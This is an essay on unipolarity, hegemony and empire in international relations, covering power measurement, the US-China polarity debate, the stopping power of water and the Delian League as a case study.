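# Unopposed power in international relations: unipolarity, hegemony and the historical record

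## Power, anarchy and what "unopposed" can mean

International relations is the academic study of how states deal with one another in war, diplomacy and trade. One of its oldest problems is what happens when one state grows so powerful that the others cannot match it, cannot stop it, or do not try. Assyria, Qin, Rome, Napoleonic France, maritime Britain and the United States have all raised this problem in some form. Scholars use several terms to discuss it. Unipolarity means, roughly, that one state has far more resources than any other. Hegemony means that one state leads or controls the foreign policy of others, and empire means that it also controls their domestic affairs.

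Some writers have recently argued that advanced artificial intelligence could give one actor dominance over all others, perhaps permanently. Whether they are right depends partly on the technology and partly on how dominance among states has worked so far.

### States with no government above them

A state system, as Hedley Bull and Adam Watson define it, is a group of states that must each take the others' behaviour into account. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) adopts this definition for cases from the Assyrian Middle East to Mesoamerica before Columbus. Contact alone does not make a system. Two kingdoms that trade silk through middlemen form one only when either has to consider how the other would respond before attacking a neighbour.

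Kaufman and colleagues define "state" broadly, as any body that acts for itself in dealings between states, especially if it controls armed force. This definition includes city-states and some tribes, but it leaves some cases hard to classify. For example, they ask whether Hezbollah after 1990 was an actor in its own right, a part of the Lebanese state, or a tool of Syria or Iran.

Most scholars describe such systems as anarchic, meaning that there is no authority above states, not that there is disorder. States under anarchy sign treaties, keep most of them, and sometimes live beside each other in peace for generations. But a state under attack has nobody to call who is both obliged and able to help. States therefore care a great deal about each other's strength, and a very strong state can worry its neighbours before it has done anything to them.

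Hierarchy is a relation in which one state has a recognised or enforced say over what another does. Some states can rule others even when no state rules the whole system, just as a town without a mayor can still have employers and employees. In *Regional hierarchy*, the political scientist David Lake (2009) says it is a fallacy of division to conclude that there is no hierarchy between any states because the system as a whole is anarchic.

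Lake measures hierarchy by how many of another state's actions the dominant state may command. If state A may forbid state B to ally with third parties but may not order it into a war, the hierarchy between them is partial. It grows if A later gains the right to order B into war. The scale runs from equality, where A commands none of B's actions, to total control, where A commands all of them, and empires lie towards the end of total control. Lake reports that nearly every Latin American state followed the United States into both world wars, often contributing few resources or none, and interprets their declarations of war as subordinates honouring a leader's claim on them.

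Lake counts only commands that the subordinate accepts as rightful, which is too narrow for much of the historical record, because control enforced by soldiers is still control. Kaufman and colleagues include Assyria's shifting control over Babylonia, which rested much more on armies than on consent. Their scale, taken from Watson, runs from pure anarchy through looser and tighter kinds of control to a single empire. They class a system as mainly hierarchic once one member dominates most of it politically and militarily.

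### Resources and influence

Ordinary speech uses "power" both for what a state has and for what it can get others to do. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, treat the distinction between the two as basic to their study of a world with one dominant state. Capabilities are material resources (population, wealth, armed force and organisation), while influence is an effect on what happens. An analyst can look up capabilities in a table, but can identify influence only in a particular dealing, when A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise have done. Any claim about influence therefore depends on a guess about what B would have done anyway. If a large state tells a small one to stay out of an alliance that the small one never meant to join, the small state's compliance is not evidence of influence.

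The Vietnam War shows that a state can have far greater resources than its opponent and still fail to get what it wants. The United States wanted to preserve a separate, non-communist South Vietnam against the communist North and the guerrillas it supported. *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland 2006) cites a count of about 6.2 million tons of bombs and other munitions that the US Air Force dropped on Indochina between 1964 and August 1973, with another 1.5 million tons from Navy and Marine aircraft. The Air Force had used 2.15 million tons in all of the Second World War. Vietnam had about 32 million people before the war, so the bombing amounted to hundreds of kilograms of explosives per person. In Quang Tri, a province near the line that divided North from South, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. North Vietnam could not retaliate on a comparable scale, yet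 its army took Saigon in April 1975, and South Vietnam collapsed.

Such failures are common enough that David Baldwin's 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics* proposed a name for them, "the paradox of unrealized power", and offered two explanations. Either the strong state had the right resources but lacked the skill or will to use them, or it had the wrong resources for the job. Baldwin compares the second case to a player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear-armed bombers may deter a nuclear attack but are no use for rescuing a ship on short notice, as the United States found when North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo* in 1968. A resource can even be a handicap. Baldwin observes that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose.

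Baldwin favours the poker explanation, arguing that political resources are hard to convert into one another. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory, but politics has no equivalent of money that would let a state exchange its nuclear deterrent for the leadership of the Third World.

The appeal to will has some basis in Vietnam, since the United States never invaded the North or used nuclear weapons. But it can be used to defend any estimate of a state's power after any defeat, because the state could always have done more. The poker explanation has a weakness too. Pushed far enough, it makes every situation unique and leaves nothing general to say about strong states. Baldwin partly accepts this objection but answers that analysts can define situations broadly, and that only a limited number of them matter much. Vietnam is also a complicated example, because the Soviet Union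 and China supplied the North, and the fear of a wider war with them limited what Washington dared to do. Some of the United States' difficulty therefore came from other states' power. Even so, anyone who had predicted the outcome from a table of resources would have been badly wrong.

### Three meanings of "unopposed"

"Unopposed power" is not an established term. Ikenberry and colleagues list the terms already in use, including empire, hegemony, unipolarity, imperium and "uni-multipolarity", and complain that having so many obscures more than it reveals. "Unopposed power" is ambiguous too, but it has the advantage of being obviously so. A state's power may be *unmatched*, meaning that no single rival has comparable resources; *irresistible*, meaning that no rival or coalition could stop the state from getting its way, however hard they tried; or *unresisted*, meaning that nobody tries to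 stop it.

These are easy to confuse, but an invented example helps distinguish them. Four states, Avel, Borro, Cass and Dorn, share a valley. Each state's score combines its population, wealth and arms, and the four scores add up to 100 points.

If Avel has 40 points and the others have 20 each, no other state comes close to Avel. But the other three have 60 points between them and a mutual defence treaty, and whenever Avel marches, their joint army turns it back at the frontier. Avel's power is unmatched, but it is not irresistible, and the others resist it every time.

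In another version of the example, Avel and Borro have 30 points each, which makes them equals on paper, and Cass and Dorn have 20 each. All four states depend on one river, which enters the valley through a gorge in Avel's territory that no army can take. When Avel shuts the sluices, the others have to accept its terms within a month. They hate this, and have attacked the gorge together three times and failed each time. Avel's power is irresistible, although Borro matches its points and all three neighbours resist it. One could fairly object that the gorge deserves a great many points, in which case Borro was never really Avel's equal. This suggests that irresistible power without superior resources is the rarest of these combinations in practice. Still, the usual lists of population, wealth and arms would have missed the gorge, which is valuable only because the other states need the water.

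In another version of the example, the scores are the same but there is no gorge. Avel proposes where the boundaries should run and what tolls the river boats should pay, and the others go along. Borro could refuse on its own, and so could Cass and Dorn together, but Cass and Dorn are glad to have the boundaries settled and Borro is busy with a disputed succession at home. Avel's power in this case is only unresisted.

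These distinctions apply to real cases, though less neatly. In *Unrest Assured*, a theory of how a world with one great power works, Monteiro defines "major powers" as the remaining states that would have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. For the years after the Cold War, Monteiro puts every nuclear-armed state other than the United States in this group: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. North Korea had far fewer overall resources than the United States but could make an invasion too dangerous to attempt, and to that extent American power was unmatched but not irresistible.

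Avoiding defeat is a low bar, and "resist" can also mean refusing a demand or forcing the strong state to give up something it already has. A small nuclear arsenal greatly helps a state survive but does little to help it force such concessions. North Vietnam was able to refuse demands without nuclear weapons. Anyone who calls a state's power irresistible should therefore specify what other states cannot prevent.

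These meanings of "unopposed" also require different evidence. Statistics can show that a state is unmatched, and the diplomatic record can show that nobody is resisting it. Whether its power is irresistible depends on what would happen if others did resist, which historians can observe directly only when someone tries. The absence of resistance therefore does not prove that resistance would fail. Scholars argue most about the United States after the Cold War. Many had expected other states to balance against it, by arming or forming alliances. Ikenberry and colleagues report that some scholars are puzzled that no such coalition has formed, while others think that balancing has begun in early or limited forms.

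States can fail to unite against a strong power for many reasons, and Kaufman and colleagues collect several from earlier writers. Each state may hope that another will take on the burden of opposing the strong one. States may be unsure which of their neighbours is the real threat. The rising power may win some of them over with a share of the gains. And a state on the front line, facing overwhelming force, may submit to a mild form of control because the alternative is destruction. Only the last of these reasons has much to do with irresistible power. In the other cases, a coalition might well have won if one had formed.

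### Over what area, and over which matters

Baldwin insists that a claim about power is incomplete unless it specifies or implies who is subject to that power (its "domain") and in what respect (its "scope"). One can therefore ask over what area a supposedly dominant state is dominant, and on which matters.

Kaufman and colleagues point out that Rome, the standard example of an empire that took over a whole system, still had neighbours outside its control, including the Pictish tribes of Scotland, the larger German tribes and the Parthian Empire to the east. They follow the political scientist Michael Doyle in asking how much of a system a state controls, whereas other writers ask only whether it controls the system. The boundaries of a system also move. As a conquering state absorbs its borderlands, the peoples beyond them come under pressure, organise their own states and become powerful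 enough that the conqueror has to deal with them. A state might therefore defeat every rival it knows of and then face new ones as the system expands.

An area can also be a stretch of sea. Napoleonic France might have come to dominate continental Europe, but Monteiro notes that it was no match for Britain's navy. Which power was strongest in Europe in 1810 therefore depends on whether the area is land or sea.

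Dominance varies just as much from one matter to another. A state may decide whom its neighbours ally with but have no say over their taxes, tariffs or religion, and Lake's scale is meant to capture this sort of variation. Strength in one matter may also fail to carry over to another. Baldwin cites the Arab oil embargo of 1973, which affected US foreign policy although none of the states behind it could have threatened to defeat the United States in war. He adds that much writing about the balance of power assumes, without saying so, that the matter at stake is the ability to win wars. This is often reasonable, since a state that can conquer its neighbours can usually set their tariffs afterwards, but Vietnam shows why the assumption should be stated.

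Even the power that the gorge gives Avel has limits of both kinds. Thirst will make Borro sign a treaty, but it won't make Borro's people loyal to a governor sent from Avel. The gorge also gives Avel no power over a fifth state beyond the hills that has its own wells. That state could ignore the valley until Borro's envoys asked it for help.

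## Unipolarity: one state in a class of its own

Unipolarity is closest to the sense of "unopposed" that means *unmatched*. Scholars classify state systems by the number of very strong states, or "poles", they contain. A unipolar system has one pole, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. These labels are simple but hard to apply. Scholars looking at much the same statistics currently describe the world in all three ways.

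### What makes a state a pole

The usual definition of a pole goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, which explains how states behave mainly by the distribution of power among them. Following Waltz, Ikenberry and colleagues define a pole as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to get what they want, and that also excels in every component of capability: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength, and organisational "competence". By this definition, Japan in 1990 was not a pole, because despite its enormous economy it had modest forces and almost no oil.

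A system is unipolar if only one state meets these criteria. There is no fixed threshold for the share of resources that state must hold. Ikenberry and colleagues ask whether its overall share puts it "unambiguously in a class by itself", which depends on the other states' shares as much as on its own. A state with 40 per cent of a system's resources stands alone if the next has 10 per cent, but not if the next has 38.

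They add that the leading state must be preponderant in all the relevant categories. The United States has never passed this test if it is taken literally. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), it has 4.3 per cent of the world's people, against 18.2 per cent for India and 17.5 per cent for China. Whether it qualifies therefore depends largely on which categories count as "relevant", and analysts have to decide for themselves how much a large population matters.

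The definition leaves out influence and whether other states see the leader's position as legitimate. Ikenberry and colleagues exclude both deliberately so that they can study how a lopsided distribution of resources affects politics. If the definition required obedience, it would already settle whether weaker states obey a unipolar power. The valley in which Avel had 40 points and its neighbours 20 each was arguably unipolar, even though the neighbours' joint army turned Avel back every time.

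Not everyone has defined unipolarity by resources. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth defined a unipolar system as one in which "a counterbalance is impossible". This condition is much stronger, close to "irresistible", and the valley would not meet it. It is also harder to check than a definition by resources, for which an analyst can start from published figures.

### Strength without authority

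Monteiro's *Conceptualizing Unipolarity* (2014) lists the three features by which Waltz described the structure of a state system: its organising principle (anarchy or hierarchy), the functions of its units, and the distribution of power among them. Unipolarity concerns only the distribution of power, so a system can have one great power and still be anarchic. Because hegemony is a form of hierarchy, Monteiro distinguishes it from unipolarity, which he treats as preponderance within anarchy. Robert Jervis's *Unipolarity: A Structural Perspective* (2009) similarly distinguishes unipolarity from empire, because unipolarity implies that many legally equal states exist, and an empire denies them that equality.

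In 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, although Turkey was an American ally with a small fraction of American resources. The United States was still a unipolar power after the refusal, but it could not command Turkey on this matter.

Hierarchy can also exist without unipolarity. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union controlled much of what its eastern European allies did, yet nearly everyone calls the international system of that period bipolar.

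### How to measure a pole

The two most common measures of a state's power are its shares of world GDP (the value of everything an economy produces in a year) and world military spending. Both are easy to find, but both depend on which prices analysts use. They can convert a country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. A haircut or a month of a soldier's time, for example, costs less in China than in the United States. Market rates better reflect what a state can buy abroad, while PPP is better for things it makes and pays for at home, which for a large country includes most of its army.

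Political scientists who want a single number covering more than money often use the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on wars and states. The formula is a plain average:

CINC = (TP + UP + IS + EC + ME + MP) ÷ 6

Each term is one state's share of the world total in one category: total population (TP), urban population (UP), iron and steel production (IS), energy consumption (EC), military expenditure (ME) or military personnel (MP). A state with a tenth of the world total in every category would score 0.1.

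Three of the six terms count people, and none measures technology or wealth per head, so the formula can produce odd rankings. The Soviet Union ranked above the United States for much of the 1970s and 1980s. China overtook the United States in the 1990s, just when most scholars were starting to call the world unipolar, and by 2012 it led by about 22 per cent to 14. Steel output was a fair guide to a state's ability to build battleships in 1910, but it is a poor guide to whether a state can build satellites.

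The project also has a formula for how unequally the great powers share their capabilities:

CON = √[(S₁² + S₂² + … + S_N² − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

N is the number of great powers and each S is one great power's share of their combined total. The result runs from 0, if all shares are equal, to 1, if one power has everything. A higher result means more concentration, but not necessarily unipolarity. Ikenberry and colleagues list the defence spending of seven major powers in 2009. The United States has 62.9 per cent of the seven-power total, and no other state has more than 9.4 per cent. The formula gives about 0.57 for these shares. It would give about 0.65 if two of the seven states had half each and the other five had nothing, so a perfectly bipolar system would score as more concentrated than one in which the United States far outspent every other state. Anyone who wants to know the number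 of poles has to look at the individual shares.

Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) raises a different objection to both GDP and CINC. It argues that they are gross measures, which ignore what a state must spend on production and on keeping its population alive, policed and protected. Only the remainder is available for use against other states. Nobody keeps accounts of this remainder for whole countries, so Beckley uses a rough substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. Of two countries with equal GDP, the one with fewer people scores higher.

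One of Beckley's main cases is nineteenth-century China and Britain. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) estimates China's GDP in 1870 at about $190 billion in 1990 dollars and Britain's at about $100 billion. By that measure China was nearly twice as strong. Yet by then Britain had won two wars against China, on the far side of the world, and taken Hong Kong. GDP per head was about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head puts Britain ahead by roughly three to one.

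That is a big improvement, though not a complete one. With Maddison's estimates for 1820, the product still puts China ahead of Britain by a little over two to one, and the First Opium War began only nineteen years later. The estimates for that period are rough, and the ranking may have changed in between. But steam-powered gunboats and a badly run Chinese government may also have mattered more than output, gross or net.

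### The United States and China, 2009 and now

In 2009 the United States accounted for 43 per cent of world defence spending and 23.3 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, according to the tables in Ikenberry and colleagues. China accounted for 7 per cent of defence spending and 7.4 per cent of GDP. The United States spent 6.7 times as much as China on defence and produced 3.2 times as much.

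China ranked second in defence spending, while Japan ranked second in GDP, with 8.3 per cent. The United States also spent $74.2 billion on military research and development, about seven times as much as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined (the table has no figure for China or Russia). No other state came close to the United States in all categories, so it met the definition of unipolarity.

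Ikenberry and colleagues overstate one point, though their case for unipolarity did not depend on it. They write that the United States probably spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but its share of world spending was 43 per cent. An earlier version of the essay, *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009), made the same claim beside a figure of 46 per cent for 2006.

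The latest military spending figures, for 2025, come from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute whose estimates most analysts use. The 2026 GDP shares below are calculated from the IMF's October 2026 forecasts at market exchange rates, as collected in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The 2025 PPP shares come directly from the IMF.

| Share of world total | United States | China | US figure divided by China's |
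|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2009 | 43% | 7% | 6.7 |
| Military spending, 2025 | 33% | 12% | 2.8 |
| GDP at market rates, 2009 | 23.3% | 7.4% | 3.2 |
| GDP at market rates, 2026 | 25.5% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| GDP at PPP, in the 2009 tables | 20.3% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| GDP at PPP, 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% | 0.7 |

China has closed much of the gap with the United States on every measure, and has overtaken it in GDP at PPP. But the American share of world GDP at market rates is slightly higher than in 2009. China's share grew mainly at the expense of rich countries other than the United States. Japan's share, also at market rates, has fallen from 8.3 per cent to about 3.4 per cent.

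SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and it attributes the 7.5 per cent fall in American military spending in 2025 mostly to a sharp drop in aid, chiefly to Ukraine. SIPRI's Nan Tian, quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, expects the decline to be short-lived and says that Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. SIPRI's total for China is an estimate converted at market exchange rates, which probably understates what the money buys. Chinese spending has risen for 31 years running. It grew by 62 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while American spending grew by 11 per cent.

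Beckley's correction, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, changes the ranking again. The United States then leads China by more than two to one at PPP and by about nine to one at market rates. An analyst using the same source for 2025 can therefore report that China is a third bigger than the United States or less than half as strong, depending on the measure.

I doubt that the nine-to-one figure deserves much trust, 

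because the same arithmetic puts Germany slightly above China at market rates, and few people would rank them that way. Even on this measure, the American lead has shrunk a great deal. The 2009 tables give a ratio of 43 to one.

### One pole, two or several?

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the best-known case that the system is still unipolar. They accept that the United States has become less dominant over the past twenty years, but place it "safely above China and far, far above every other country". They argue that other states cannot match it by building up their own arms or by forming alliances. Pål Røren's *Unipolarity Is Not Over Yet* (2024) also argues that the system remains unipolar.

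Military reach is probably the strongest part of this case. After the Cold War, only the United States could send a large force to any region of the world and keep it supplied there, and Ikenberry and colleagues expected this to last a long time. Such a force needs bases, transport aircraft, satellites and experienced crews, which take decades to build up. China has started building this capacity. SIPRI reports that its H-20 strategic bomber reached initial operational capability in 2025, but the bomber does not give China a worldwide network of bases.

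Reach is a slightly unfair test, though, because the United States has to cross an ocean to fight almost anyone, while the places China cares most about are near its own coast. Robert Ross argued in *The Geography of the Peace* (1999) that East Asia was bipolar even if the world was not.

Beckley's *There Is Only One Sphere of Influence* (2026) makes a different argument for American primacy. It contends that the United States has a consolidated sphere of its own, while China and Russia cannot control even their own regions. This may well be true, but it is about influence, not resources. China could match the United States in resources and still face neighbours such as Japan and India that refuse to do what it wants.

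The case for bipolarity starts from the gap between China and the states below it. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of the American one at market rates and nearly four times the size of Germany's, the third largest. Scholars also readily called the Soviet Union a pole, although on Maddison's estimates its GDP in 1973 was only about 43 per cent of the American figure. Those estimates use purchasing power parity, and on that measure China's economy is now a third larger than that of the United States. If the Soviet Union qualified as a pole, it is hard to see why China's economy would be too small for China to qualify.

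Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) uses historical comparisons of this kind to argue that China is a superpower. Randall Schweller's *Broken Cycle* (2026) calls the present system "unbalanced bipolarity" and likens it to the years from 1945 to 1970, when the United States was also well ahead of its only rival.

The Soviet Union arguably earned its place with its army and nuclear arsenal, whereas China spends only about 35 per cent as much on its forces as the United States does. On that measure, China is closer to Russia than to the United States. But the gap partly reflects choice, since China devotes an estimated 1.7 per cent of its GDP to its military and the United States 3.1 per cent. If China spent the same share as the United States, its budget would be about $613 billion instead of $336 billion, and the United States would spend less than 1.6 times as much as China, down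 from 2.8 times. The extra money would not immediately buy experience or allies, but a definition based on resources should give some weight to resources that a state has chosen not to use.

Those who argue that the world is multipolar generally set a lower bar for counting a state as a pole. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) counts a state as a great power if it could put up a serious fight, though not necessarily win, in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state, and has a nuclear deterrent that could survive an attack. Russia has a claim by that standard, and in 2019 Mearsheimer described the system as moving from unipolarity to multipolarity. Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper add in *Yes, the World Is Multipolar* (2023) that poles do not have to be equal. The European great powers before 1945 were unequal, and scholars still call that system multipolar.

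Russia's economy is about 13 per cent the size of China's. Its military budget of $190 billion took 7.5 per cent of its GDP in 2025, and it was spending the money on a long war of attrition against a much smaller neighbour. India has the population but spends less than a tenth as much as the United States on its forces. The most plausible third pole is Europe, which is not a single state. The European Union's economy is slightly larger than China's at market rates, and the European members of NATO spent $559 billion on their militaries in 2025, two-thirds more than China. A European government with control of all this would be a pole at once. But dozens of governments make the decisions, so Europe falls short on organisation, which is one of the capabilities on Waltz's list.

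On Waltz's criteria, the case for multipolarity looks weakest. Choosing between unipolarity and bipolarity is harder. The United States is still the strongest state overall, but it is no longer *unambiguously* in a class by itself, because another state's economy is larger on one standard measure and two-thirds the size on the other. Ikenberry and colleagues expected times when nobody could determine the polarity of the system. They rightly thought 2009 was not one of them, but 2026 may be. If a label is needed, lopsided bipolarity fits the distribution of resources somewhat better than unipolarity.

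### Huntington's "uni-multipolarity"

Some of the disagreement is older than China's rise. In *The Lonely Superpower* (1999), Samuel Huntington denied that the world was unipolar even at the height of American dominance. He described the United States as pre-eminent in every domain of power, but reserved "unipolar" for a system in which one superpower could settle important international issues alone and no combination of other states could prevent it. Rome came close to this in its own world.

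Huntington saw the world of 1999 as a "uni-multipolar" hybrid, with one superpower and several major regional powers, among them Russia, China, India, Brazil, and France and Germany acting together. The superpower could stop combinations of the others from acting on key issues, but it needed help from some of them to settle anything.

This definition is based on outcomes, so Huntington and the scholars who called the world of 1999 unipolar could agree on every state's budget and still disagree on the label. Its advantage is that it describes what diplomats experience. Its disadvantage is that one has to guess whether the superpower could have acted alone when it chose not to. It also fails to distinguish being unable to act alone from finding it cheaper to have help.

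Huntington expected uni-multipolarity to last one or two decades before the system became truly multipolar. He was thinking of a general rise of regional powers, but since then Japan, Germany and France have all lost ground, and most of the gain in resources has gone to China.

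## Hegemony and empire: degrees of control over other states

Huntington's question of whether a superpower could settle important issues alone is about control over other states, which is usually called hegemony or empire. Scholars use both terms loosely. Some use hegemony to mean leadership that other states accept because they benefit from it. Many writers on state systems use the word more narrowly, for one state's command over others, and this usage is very old.

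### Hegemonia and arche

Homer's *Iliad* uses the word *hegemon* for the commanders who led the 29 Greek contingents to Troy. Later Greek historians applied *hegemonia* to whole states, and Wilkinson (2008), in *Hêgemonía*, traces the term through their works. Translators have rendered it as leadership, command, supremacy, lordship and empire, among other things. Wilkinson finds that in all these uses the weaker states obey the hegemon's orders, especially in a joint war. Wealth and cultural prestige could help a city become a hegemon, but they were not part of the word's meaning.

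The Greeks had another word, *arche*, which means "rule". Some of their historians tried to reserve it for rule by force and to use *hegemonia* for leadership based on merit and on consent that the followers could withdraw. Sparta's allies withdrew their consent in 477 BC, and command at sea passed to Athens without a fight. The Spartan Pausanias had led the Greek alliance to victory over the Persians at Plataea, but he treated the allies harshly, and they preferred the Athenian generals Aristides and Cimon. Wilkinson thinks such transfers were rare, and notes that the Athenian orator Isocrates still recalled this one fondly more than a century later.

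The distinction between hegemony and empire was never firm. According to the classicist John Wickersham, whom Wilkinson cites, it is clearest in Herodotus, ambiguous in Thucydides and Xenophon, and absent in Ephorus. The geographer Strabo listed the countries Rome had conquered and subdued, but called the result a hegemony and Rome's subjects its allies. Dominant states and their admirers have an obvious reason to prefer the milder word, so their use of "hegemony" is weak evidence that a state was not an empire.

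### Doyle's test and Watson's scale

Consent is hard to observe, because an ally that obeys out of fear has good reason to sound loyal. Michael Doyle, in *Empires* (1986), offers a test that does not depend on the weaker state's motives. Under hegemony the stronger state controls only the weaker one's foreign policy, while under empire it controls domestic policy as well. A treaty of 314 BC, which Wilkinson quotes from the historian Diodorus, fits Doyle's description of hegemony almost perfectly, because it left most of the Greek cities of Sicily "autonomous under the hegemony of Syracuse".

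Doyle defines empire as control over another society's *effective* sovereignty. The control can be formal or informal, and the stronger state can get it by force or with local collaborators, so an empire need not annex territory. In the valley of the earlier examples, if Avel only forbids Cass to ally with Dorn, that is hegemony. If Avel also chooses Cass's ministers and writes its criminal code, Cass is part of an empire, even if it remains formally independent. The test gives no clear answer if Avel instead orders Cass to keep 5,000 soldiers ready for joint wars, because the order concerns foreign policy but Cass has to tax its farmers to obey it. The same difficulty comes up with Athens.

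Kaufman and colleagues adopt Doyle's definition of hegemony and note that it allows a system to have two or more hegemons at once, each with its own followers. Such a system might behave differently from a bipolar one full of small independent states. Greece had a similar arrangement when, according to Diodorus, Sparta and Athens settled their rivalry by recognising Sparta's leadership on land and Athens's at sea.

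Adam Watson's *The Evolution of International Society* (1992) uses a finer scale of control. Independent states, at one end, make their own decisions at home and abroad. Argos, which refused to follow Sparta, was independent. Under hegemony, a leading state largely determines how the others deal with one another but leaves them to govern themselves. Corinth usually followed Sparta to war but ran its own affairs at home. Suzerainty adds an acknowledged overlord. The kings of Korea accepted their titles from China's Ming emperors and sent them tribute, while Korean officials governed the country.

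Under dominion, the overlord decides part of how the weaker state is governed, but that state keeps a separate identity. Hyderabad, one of the largest princely states in British India, had its own ruler, courts and coinage, but also a British Resident whose advice the ruler could not safely ignore. Under empire in the strict sense, the last of Watson's steps, the centre administers other communities directly, as British officials did in Bengal. Doyle's line between hegemony and empire therefore falls between suzerainty and dominion, which makes Doyle's "empire" broader than Watson's.

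The steps are uneven because suzerainty depends on a recognised title, while the others depend on actual control. In most years the Ming court asked less of Korea as its suzerain than Sparta asked of Corinth as its hegemon, although suzerainty stands higher on the scale. Relations can also move down the scale. The Ming conquered Vietnam in 1407 and made it a province, but Vietnamese rebels drove them out twenty years later, and Vietnam went back to sending tribute under its new ruler. Watson thought this reflected a general tendency for systems near either extreme to move back towards the middle.

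### Mearsheimer's only great power

Mearsheimer's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014) defines a hegemon as "the only great power in the system", which is much closer to unipolarity than to anything in Doyle or Watson. By this definition, a state that commanded twenty neighbours would still not be a hegemon if there were another great power.

Mearsheimer argues that no state can become a global hegemon, and that a great power can at most dominate its own region. His only modern example of a regional hegemon is the United States in the Western Hemisphere. It expanded across the continent by purchase and war, and by the end of the nineteenth century it had left the European great powers with little influence in the Americas. Napoleonic France, Germany under the Kaiser and again under Hitler, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all tried to dominate their regions and failed. The restriction to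 modern history matters because, as Kaufman and colleagues observe, many ancient systems occupied a single region, so a state that dominated its region dominated the whole system.

The main obstacle to global hegemony is what Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* calls "the stopping power of water". To conquer a great power, a state needs a very large army to beat its rival's army and occupy its territory. If an ocean lies between them, ships can carry only part of that army at a time, and the enemy can sink them on the way. Once the first troops land, the defender can bring up reinforcements by road and rail faster than the attacker can land them. The invaders' food and ammunition also have to come by sea. A state with the larger army overall can therefore be weaker where it lands. Mearsheimer adds that even minor powers are hard to rule once conquered, because nationalism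 makes their people resist.

In *War and Peace*, a review of Mearsheimer's book, Rosecrance (2002) objects that Japan crossed the sea and conquered much of East Asia. Mearsheimer argues that Japan's opponents there were weak, whereas Britain and the United States faced strong ones in Europe. Rosecrance replies that the outcome then depended on the strength of the opponents rather than on the water.

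European states conquered colonies across every ocean, which counts against the idea that water stops armies by itself. But Mearsheimer's claim is about attacks on rival great powers, and the events of 1940 suggest that water mattered there. Germany defeated France, which had a much larger army than Britain, in six weeks, then stopped at a strait about 21 miles wide because it could not win control of the air or match the Royal Navy. Britain's air and naval forces were part of its strength, as Rosecrance would say, but a navy would have been of little use on a land border. Water seems to multiply a defender's existing strength, so it helps little when the defender has almost none. The Allied landing in Normandy in 1944 also fits this reading, since most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union.

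The argument depends on a particular technology of war, in which conquest requires many soldiers on the spot, they and their supplies travel mainly by sea, and a defender can sink ships and hold a coast. Missiles cross oceans easily, so the argument also depends on no state being able to bombard a great power into submission without suffering terrible retaliation. Mearsheimer accepts this and makes an exception for nuclear superiority, meaning the ability to destroy a rival's society without serious damage to one's own. A state with that advantage would not need to land an army. Any other means of disarming a distant great power would also be an exception, though it would not by itself solve the problem of governing a hostile population.

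Mearsheimer's definition of a hegemon is hard to apply to the recent past. In *War and International Politics* (Mearsheimer 2025), a period of unipolarity ends when China and Russia become great powers again, by about 2017. The 2014 text explains "unipolar" as meaning that America is the only great power in the international system. It also defines a hegemon as the only great power in the system, yet Mearsheimer denies there that the United States is a global hegemon. The obvious solution is to require that a hegemon be able to subdue the other states as well as outrank them. But the definition would then depend partly on control, and counting great powers would not be enough to apply it.

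### Athens and the Delian League

The Delian League is a good test of these definitions because Athens began as the chosen leader of an alliance and ended by ruling most of its members. Most of the story comes from Thucydides, an Athenian general who lived through its later part.

Greek cities around the Aegean founded the Delian League in the winter of 478–477 BC to continue the war against Persia, and they chose Athens to lead it. Athenian officials decided which members would supply ships and which would pay money instead. The first year's payments came to 460 talents of silver. A talent was roughly a month's pay for the crew of a warship. The money was kept on the sacred island of Delos, where the members also met in council. Thucydides describes the allies as autonomous at this stage.

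Many of Athens's allies soon tired of long campaigns and asked to pay instead of serving. Athens spent the money on its own fleet. When an ally later rebelled, it had few ships and little experience of war, and it faced a navy it had helped pay for. By 431 BC only Chios and Lesbos, two large islands off the coast of Asia Minor, still contributed ships of their own. Nobody had forced the allies to make this exchange, so it is hard to reconcile with any definition that treats consent as the opposite of empire.

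Naxos tried to leave the league in about 470 BC. Athens besieged the island and forced it back in, and Thucydides calls this the first time an ally lost its freedom against the established custom. Thasos rebelled in 465 after a quarrel with Athens over a mine and trading posts on the mainland opposite. It held out into a third year. Athens then made it pull down its walls, hand over its fleet and give up the mine.

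Historians usually date the treasury's move from Delos to Athens to 454, because Athenian inscriptions begin in that year to record the share of the tribute set aside for the goddess Athena. A Persian victory over an Athenian expedition in Egypt may have been the reason for the move, or the excuse. According to Wilkinson, Athens came to decide alone how to use the common funds and forces, and spent some of the money on benefits for its own people and politicians.

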